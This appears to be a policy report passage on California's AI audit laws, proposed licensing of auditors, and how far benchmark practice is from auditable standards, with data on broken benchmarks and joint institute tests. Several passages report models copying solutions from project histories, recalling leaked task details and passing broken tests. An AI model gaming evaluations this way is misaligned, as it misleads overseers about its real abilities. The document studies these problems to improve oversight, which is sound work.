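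An IVO can take payment from the company at reasonable market rates, but no part of the payment may depend on the result. This rule removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but not others. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used credits that OpenAI paid for, and that the tokens cost $400,000. Such credits don't depend on a favourable finding, but they still give an auditor a reason to stay on good terms with the company, so the agency should ask applicants to disclose free computing as well as fees.

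Each IVO must report every year on its methods, its governance and changes in its funding. The agency must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. It must also accept existing audits where they meet its requirements, so a developer with a recent SOC 2 report could use it for the requirements that overlap.

Under an earlier version of the bill, a state commission would have written a "minimum compliance standard" and an "advanced safety standard" for audits, according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final law has no commission, and the agency decides who is a competent auditor but does not itself decide what a safe model is. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls this a voluntary, flexible framework, and the law expressly does not require any developer to hire an IVO.

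Developers may want an audit anyway because of a clause about lawsuits. If someone sues over harm that an AI system caused, an audit that followed a standard identified under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A guide on Mondaq says the meaning is unclear but suggests that courts may count the audit in the company's favour. They could just as well count it against the company. For example, if hackers use a model to shut down a hospital's network, and an audit three months earlier found the misuse filter sound, the developer can argue that it took reasonable care. If the audit instead found that four large customers had no filter, and the developer did nothing, the victims' lawyers will want to show the jury the report as evidence against the developer.

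The clause refers to how the audit was done and doesn't mention who did it, so an audit by a registered auditor without the IVO credential may count too. Failing to follow one of the identified standards doesn't by itself make a company liable.

### When the Californian rules begin

Published accounts of the deadlines conflict, partly because Newsom changed them nine days after signing the laws. Mondaq's guide gives two dates for the register, 1 May and 1 December 2027. The text of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* shows which dates are correct.

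| Step | Deadline in the law | Deadline in the order |
|---|---|---|
| Agency publishes the criteria and procedures for IVOs | 1 January 2028 | 1 May 2027 |
| Agency opens the register of auditors | 1 January 2029 | 1 December 2027 |
| Nobody may offer or conduct a covered audit without registering | 1 January 2029 | No change |

The governor can tell an agency to work faster, but the order doesn't make the ban on unregistered audits start any sooner. For 13 months, auditors will be able to register but won't have to. A developer that wants to be taken seriously could hire only registered auditors during that time.

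### The November 2026 recommendations

The same order asked the agency to examine stricter laws with the help of national experts. Its report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, appeared in November, and Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises it. The state would set mandatory baseline standards for AI companies, and outsiders would have to test and verify models throughout training, development and use. This would restore a stronger version of the state standards that the legislature removed from SB 813.

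IVOs would need a licence under the proposal. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports, citing the Anadolu Agency, that IVOs would turn the state's standards into test procedures, assess models continuously and give regulators unredacted findings. The state would thus receive findings that AB 1405 currently lets the developer withhold. It could also revoke the licence of an IVO that lost its independence or expertise.

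If IVOs write the tests, they could replace an outdated test without waiting for a new law. But if developers choose their IVO, the one with the easiest test may get the most clients. The report suggests that the state consider assigning auditors to companies, which would give IVOs less reason to write easy tests. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* quotes Rif Saurous of METR, who told state senators that auditors are "under soft pressure" to keep good relations with the companies.

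The report also recommends a surcharge on the fees that companies pay auditors, to fund a public computing cloud called CalCompute. This would give developers slightly more reason to cut an audit's scope. At a rate of 10%, a developer would pay an extra $50,000 on a $500,000 audit and $100,000 on a $1 million audit. Audits by organizations that charge no fee, such as METR, would raise nothing for the cloud. A levy on developers' revenue would avoid both problems.

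None of this is law. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and on the power to shut models down. His statement, as CalMatters quotes it, doesn't mention licensed auditors. Anthropic said it was encouraged that the report had moved the discussion of independent evaluation forward, but its statement doesn't endorse having the state assign auditors. The report covers only catastrophic risk. Its coauthors argue that credentialed auditors will later make it easier to test for harms such as discrimination, but an auditor who knows how to contain an AI agent that hacks may know little about lending law.

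### Do mandates produce minimal compliance?

Some people who want better audits doubt that the law should require them. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the least they can when they commission an assessment only to comply with the law. Assessors then find it harder to persuade the company to make deeper changes. Engineers who would point out weak points to an assessor they had invited may answer only the required questions when the assessment is mandatory.

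Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get an independent audit for bias each year and publish a summary. In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) looked at 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. The others hadn't necessarily broken the law, because it gives employers a lot of discretion to decide whether their tools are covered, and outsiders can't see how they decided.

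Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, warns that companies may voluntarily test their models for show, to reassure the public, and she thinks strong legal requirements can prevent that. Developers have not offered generous terms under the voluntary system. OpenAI gave SecureBio four days, and evaluators worry about whether they will be invited back. A company that is legally required to have an audit can't threaten to go without one, but it can still threaten to hire a different auditor.

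These two views conflict less than they seem to, because the harm O'Shaughnessy describes depends on the law's minimum requirements. In New York City, employers could decide that the law didn't apply to them. In Illinois, a large frontier developer can't avoid the audit so easily, but it can write a framework that is easy to satisfy. If a law required developers to give outside evaluators 20 business days, the released model and a version without safeguards, even a developer that did only the minimum would give them more than SecureBio got.

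A fixed minimum can still become the most that anyone does. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists suggests that evaluators share their results so that others can judge the quality of their work. That would give auditors a reason to exceed the legal minimum, since competitors and future clients could see whether they had. For this to work, AB 1405 reports would have to go to someone other than the developer. O'Shaughnessy's group also wants audits to examine the incentives inside AI companies. A law can help by giving auditors the right to see bonus schemes and release deadlines, which few companies would volunteer, but it can't make managers act on the auditors' findings.

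## How far is current practice from a standard that can be audited?

California's AB 1405 requires auditors to follow recognised industry standards where appropriate ones exist. Most guidance on AI evaluations would not help them, because they couldn't tell whether anyone had followed it. An auditor can check a requirement only if it specifies four things: the object to examine, the criterion it must meet, the evidence needed, and a rule for deciding whether that evidence is sufficient. For example, "Evaluators should elicit the model's abilities adequately" specifies an object and a vague criterion, but not what evidence is needed or how to decide whether it is sufficient.

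### Clauses that an auditor could already check

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has written some requirements that settle all four. *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard* (Black, Arbeid and colleagues) sets out what outsiders must supply when they submit a new test of AI agents for the institute's collection. The document is undated but uses the name the institute had until February 2025.

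| What the submission must show | Evidence | It passes if |
|---|---|---|
| The test is solvable | A log of a frontier model or a person doing it | The log contains at least one completed sample, or one per category if the test has several |
| The scoring works | Unit tests, which are short programs that each check one piece of code | Every custom tool and scorer has them |
| The institute can detect leaks | A canary string in the description file | The string is there, unaltered |
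| The code follows the template | The institute's automatic checks | The code passes all of them |
| Nobody has to grade by hand | The scoring code | It has no manual step |

A program could check several of these in seconds. The items that are harder to check are in a separate list of recommendations, where Black and colleagues ask for tests that measure one ability robustly, draw on an expert's advice, and probably won't be saturated for 12 to 24 months. An auditor can't confirm the last until that time has passed.

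Separating the two lists was sensible, but the compulsory one mostly covers whether the software works. A test could meet every item on it and still measure the wrong thing. The rule on solvable tasks is also weak, because a developer can satisfy it with a log of one task that works even if 30 of 100 tasks are impossible. Requiring a completed log for every task would take more work but would be just as easy to check.

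### Five recommendations as requirements

The table below rewrites five common recommendations for evaluators as "shall" clauses. The numbers in it are only illustrative.

| Recommendation | A "shall" version | Can anyone set the pass mark? |
|---|---|---|
| Define the construct | Before the first scored run, the evaluator shall file a dated definition of the ability, a list of what it leaves out, and a reason for using each type of task | Yes for whether the document exists, no for whether it is any good |
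| Elicit adequately | The evaluator shall report scores at three or more token budgets, each double the last, and shall call the highest score a lower bound unless she can show that the last doubling added less than a margin fixed in advance | Yes for the budget, no for the prompts and harness |
| Validate the judge | Two qualified people shall grade a random sample of 200 answers that includes every model and language tested. The verdict shall still hold after the evaluator corrects for the judge's errors | Yes, but separately for each test |
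| Check for cheating | In a capability test, the evaluator shall run an agent that does nothing and exclude every task it passes. A person shall read every run that a scanner flags and 100 random others | Yes for the agent that does nothing, no for how much cheating the scanner may miss |
| Disclose conflicts | The evaluator shall list every payment, free service, shareholding and job offer from the past 24 months that links it, its staff or its large donors to an AI developer, or state that there were none | Yes for completeness. Someone has to decide which conflicts disqualify an evaluator |

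Judging the quality of a definition is hard even for specialists. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks using a shared list of questions. For 46 of the benchmark papers, a second review agreed only moderately with the first, with an average kappa of 0.52. On a yes-or-no question, that corresponds to giving the same answer about 76% of the time. If auditors agreed no better than this, the result of an audit would depend partly on who carried it out.

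Elicitation is easier to audit when it can be measured on a scale, as a token budget can. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) reports tests of two open models on hacking puzzles. One of them, Model E, ran out of tokens on about 81% of the tasks it failed in the harder set. Doubling the budget from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes, because the model mostly repeated plans that had already failed. An auditor who only counted how often the model hit the limit would have rejected the budget as too small, even though it was large enough.

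The requirement can't include a fixed token budget either, because AISI later found that stronger models were still improving at 100 million tokens. But a committee can set a threshold below which further gains don't matter. On a small benchmark, the evaluator usually won't have enough data to show that the gain is below that threshold, so she will have to report her score as a lower bound, which is accurate. Prompts and harnesses can't be ordered on a scale the way token budgets can, so however many she has tried, the next one might work better.

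Published measures of agreement between LLM judges and people vary widely. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026), a multilingual test of agents, reports a kappa of 0.97 between its judge and the majority of human graders on 153 agent runs. In the joint exercise, two judges assessed whether an agent had behaved safely. One disagreed with people in 15–36% of cases and the other in 23–41%, depending on the language. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) lists one study with an average kappa of 0.49 when judges compared two answers and 0.31 when they rated one answer at a time. It also lists studies that never checked the judge against people and others that used different measures.

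A general pass mark for judges, such as a kappa of 0.8, would therefore be arbitrary. The pass mark should depend on how close the result is to the limit. If the limit is 20% of tasks solved and the judge marks 12% as solved, the verdict holds as long as the judge could have missed correct answers on no more than 8% of the tasks. At 18%, the margin is only 2% of the tasks, and the same judge might not be accurate enough.

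Running an agent that does nothing is an easy way to check a benchmark. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) tried this on an airline customer-service benchmark. The agent returned empty answers and still passed 38% of the tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o. Some customers in the test ask for things the rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the scoring program counted an empty answer as a correct refusal.

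Conflicts of interest need less scientific work than any other part of an auditable standard. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the page for a benchmark of very difficult mathematics, states that OpenAI helped fund the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. An auditor could check this against the contract. A legislature can't determine by law how much cheating a scanner misses, but it can limit conflicts of interest even though nobody can measure how much they affect results, as California did when it barred some former employees of a developer from auditing that developer for 12 months.

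### How good are the tests themselves?

An evaluator could comply with all five clauses and still rely on a faulty benchmark. Bean and colleagues' review suggests that weak benchmarks are common even at leading research conferences. They started with 46,114 papers from 2018 to 2024, narrowed them to 2,189 by keyword and to 522 with a language model, and had people choose the final 445.

Of the 445 papers Bean and colleagues reviewed, about 78% defined what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, such as that of "harmlessness". Only 53% offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it claimed to, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks. Bean and colleagues also warn against using questions just because they are readily available. For example, a mathematics exam that forbids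 calculators uses numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it won't predict its performance with larger numbers.

The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. Most papers had only one main reviewer, and given how often reviewers disagreed, the exact percentages are uncertain. The review also relies on what the papers report. A researcher may have validated a benchmark without saying so, or described it well but made mistakes in the answer key.

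Another way to check validity is to compare models' scores across benchmarks. If two benchmarks measure the same ability, scores on them should correlate, and more strongly than with scores on tests of something else. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts this method to 56 benchmarks. The method would suit an auditor because it produces numbers, but scores can also correlate because two benchmarks share a flaw.

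Checks of individual test items have found worse problems.

| Benchmark | What reviewers examined | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (500 software repairs) | 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 didn't consistently solve in 64 attempts | Serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 |
| SWE-bench Pro (731 public programming tasks) | 286 tasks that an automatic filter had flagged | 200 broken tasks according to AI agents with a researcher's final judgement, 249 according to engineers; 27.4% and 34.1% of the benchmark |
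| FrontierMath (350 mathematics problems) | The whole set, with the help of AI | Errors in 42% |

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a check of SWE-bench Verified in which at least six software engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks. The most common fault was a test that required details the instructions didn't mention. In one task, the scoring program required a function called "get_annotation". A model could fix the bug perfectly and still fail because it gave its function another name.

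The 59.4% applies only to tasks that were difficult for o3, but it amounts to 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark. A model that solved everything else would score about 84%, and the best published score at the time was 80.9%. Most of the remaining room for improvement was therefore in tasks that were nearly impossible to solve legitimately. Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its reasoning included information from the release notes of a later version of the software. OpenAI also used GPT-5 to probe three models from different companies, and all three could reproduce details of tasks or solutions they should not have been exposed to.

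OpenAI examined only tasks that o3 often failed, so it would have missed most tasks whose tests were too easy to pass. Zhu and colleagues cite research showing that agents passed the tests for 5.2% of SWE-bench Verified's tasks without a correct repair, and that better tests would have changed 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement, then checked it too. The best score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken and retracts the recommendation. Five engineers reviewed each flagged task, but the other 445 tasks did not get the same scrutiny, so the true share could be higher.

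A model that scores 80.3% has passed about 587 tasks. Even if it solved every sound task, it must also have passed at least 56 broken ones by the lower count, or 105 by the higher. Some broken tasks have tests that check too little, so an incomplete solution passes. This was the fault the engineers named most often for about 69 tasks, or 9.4% of the benchmark. To pass the other broken tasks, models must have guessed or remembered requirements that the instructions omitted, unless the engineers judged the tasks too strictly. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

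OpenAI has an interest in which benchmarks people use, because those benchmarks also rank its models. But any programmer can check the examples it published from SWE-bench Verified, and its criticism also undermined its own recommendation.

FrontierMath shows that a benchmark written and vetted by experts can still contain serious errors. Mathematicians wrote and checked its problems, many of which would take a researcher hours or days to solve. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. The corrected version, released a month later, repaired 135 problems and removed 12. Epoch AI keeps all but 12 of the problems private so that developers can't train on them, so few outsiders could have found the errors. But it publishes a dated record of the changes and keeps the old version available, so an auditor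 can tell which version produced a score.

Zhu and colleagues turned such experience into a checklist for agent benchmarks, with items such as whether agents are fully isolated from the answers. They applied it to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had faulty methods for judging success, seven had tasks that an agent could pass without the relevant ability or fail despite having it, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. They also used the checklist to improve CVE-Bench, a test of hacking skill, which cut the overestimate of agents' performance by 33 percentage points.

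A standard could therefore add a clause on the benchmark itself, such as "Independent specialists shall examine 60 items chosen at random and publish the number of faulty ones." If they find no faulty items, the evaluator can be 95% confident that no more than about 5% of the benchmark is faulty. The sample has to include items that models pass as well as items they fail. If five specialists each spent an hour on every item, the review would take 300 hours of work, which is a lot for a small evaluator but little for a benchmark that many companies use.

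### What happened when several institutes ran the same test

Even a sound benchmark is a poor basis for a verdict if two laboratories get different scores from it. The governments' Network has run at least three joint exercises on such problems. In late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same open model, Llama 3.1 405B, on three public benchmarks. International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives the results for two of them:

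| Institute | School mathematics, first result | School mathematics, after debugging | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9% | 96.2% | 77.5% |
| United Kingdom | 94.8% | 94.8% | 73.3% |
| United States | 96.4% | 96.4% | 82.7% |

All three institutes had given the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step in the mathematics test. They shared their code and logs, and traced the gap in scores to how their software extracted the final answer and how long it let the model write. If a rule had required a score of 95%, only the American institute would have passed the model at first, and the British one would still have failed it after debugging.

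The gap in reading comprehension arose because the American team had spent extra time adapting its prompt and asked for step-by-step reasoning, while the other two teams used basic instructions. All three approaches are defensible, so a standard has to specify which one to use for a given claim.

The second exercise tested safeguards in ten languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). Nine governments' institutes or offices contributed to the report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), but they didn't run nine separate tests. As *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* points out, Singapore ran both models on its own platform for every language. Kenya graded and analysed the Kiswahili answers but didn't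 choose the models or repeat the test.

Singapore also ran most of the third exercise's main strand, which tested two agents on 156 tasks about fraud and leaked information in each of nine languages. France and Korea tried variations. The human graders sometimes disagreed about what counted as safe, such as whether an agent may send a patient's details to a doctor without removing the name. The LLM judges were usually more lenient than the human graders but stricter in Mandarin Chinese, so a correction based on one language could make scores in another less accurate.

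According to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025), the United Kingdom, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the other strand, on hacking. They varied the settings of two models on two sets of puzzles. The choice of puzzle set affected the success rate most, while changing the prompt or removing a tool made no significant difference. A search of the logs found signs of faults in the test environment in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. In one puzzle, four of ten attempts failed solely because the instructions called a file "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py".

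The report's summary also contradicts its results. Higher temperature hurt Model E and left Model F unaffected, but the summary swaps the two models, so a reader who used only the summary would adjust the wrong one. Seah and colleagues made this mistake even with contributors from nine governments' teams, so an ordinary evaluator can easily make it too. A standard could require someone who didn't write the summary to check every statement in it against the results.

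These exercises improved methods, as intended. They don't show whether a written standard would lead separate laboratories to the same verdict, because no group of laboratories worked independently from one text and then compared results. Laboratories in other fields routinely do this through proficiency testing, in which an organiser sends each of them the same sample and compares the answers. For AI, the organiser could give five evaluators the same model and the same clauses, and have them work without contacting one another. If their verdicts differed, the organiser would know which clauses to rewrite before any law relied on them.

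### Is it too early to fix a standard?

The history of the two coding benchmarks is a good argument for waiting to set a standard. OpenAI withdrew support for SWE-bench Verified 18 months after its release, less than half the time ISO/IEC took to produce one document on testing. If a committee had copied OpenAI's February 2026 advice into a standard, OpenAI would have retracted the advice long before the standard was published.

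Naming a benchmark in a standard also makes it a target, even for developers who don't cheat. As Bean and colleagues point out, when many teams keep whatever changes raise a score, they gradually select methods that suit that one test. A compulsory test would strengthen this effect, because a developer that needs a pass to sell its model has more reason to practise on similar tasks.

A certificate can also give people false reassurance. A customer who reads that a coding agent "meets the standard" won't know that a third of the tasks behind the certificate were broken. A standard may also draw attention away from whatever it leaves out. NIST's *Outline* (2025) for a standard on AI testing acknowledges that evaluators can't turn some objectives into testable criteria. If a certificate covers only the testable objectives, a company may stop working on the rest.

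Waiting to set a standard also has drawbacks. Without an agreed procedure, two honest institutes can differ by more than nine points on the same model, and a developer can quote whichever result it prefers. Auditors have to invent their own criteria or accept the developer's. The EU's AI Act already requires standardised protocols for testing the most capable models, and under California's SB 813 an audit can count in court if it followed an identified standard. If experts don't write that standard, officials and judges will have to choose from whatever exists.

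Shared tests also make errors easier to find. Researchers discovered the faults in SWE-bench Verified because it was public and nearly every developer reported a score on it. If each evaluator used private tasks, a similar share of those tasks might be broken and nobody would notice.

Most of the objections apply to standards that name a benchmark or fix a method, not to requirements that evaluators keep logs, publish a judge's error rate or disclose who paid them. Those requirements will still apply to the next model, and companies can't gain much by training for them. But rules about process can also fail. Three experts independently reviewed every candidate task for SWE-bench Verified, and mathematicians vetted FrontierMath. Both would have satisfied a clause that said "specialists shall review every item". The clause on random samples is better because it covers what the specialists found.

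### Fixed rules with short-lived annexes

As a compromise, NIST covers methods only in an appendix to its draft. It calls the list "necessarily incomplete" and has asked for better ideas about where to put the methods.

A catalogue of options doesn't give an auditor a pass rule, though. For tests that decide something, an annex would have to name a default method and say when it stops being valid. An entry might read:

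> Short-program flaws, version 3.2, supports claims about finding flaws in programs of up to 500 lines, but not claims about attacking networks. Of 60 items sampled, 1 is known to be faulty. The test is valid until 30 June 2028, or sooner if two developers' models score above 90%, reviewers find more than 5% of the items faulty, or the answers leak.

The expiry date addresses the complaint about saturation, and the stated limits make a certificate less likely to mislead. Evaluators should use the version in force when they file their plan, so that they can't choose whichever version gives the better result. The plan should lapse if testing doesn't start within, say, 30 days. Otherwise, a developer could reserve an easy test just before it expires. When an entry expires, certificates that relied on it should show that it has expired.

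Someone has to maintain the annex, and the obvious candidates don't fit well. If it were a binding part of an ISO standard, changing it would mean going back to the national bodies. NIST doesn't expect to maintain its draft after handing it over. The Network works quickly and could probably keep up, but its members would be approving methods they use themselves, so they would need to publish their reasons and let outsiders challenge an entry.

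According to UK AISI, the Network's members already agree that evaluators should state their objective before they design or run a test, describe each evaluation separately, and include estimates of uncertainty. All three points could go into the fixed part, and they would need little extra wording for an auditor to check them. But participants at the same meeting could not agree on how flexible a reporting template should be, so even the fixed part still needs negotiation.

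The annex would have no entry for some claims. There is no agreed way to measure how likely a model is to deceive its users, and NIST doubts that testing can ever fully settle some disputed questions about ethical behaviour. The fixed rules should specify what an auditor does in that case. She could still confirm that the developer ran the tests it described and reported them honestly, but she should refuse to certify the claim itself.
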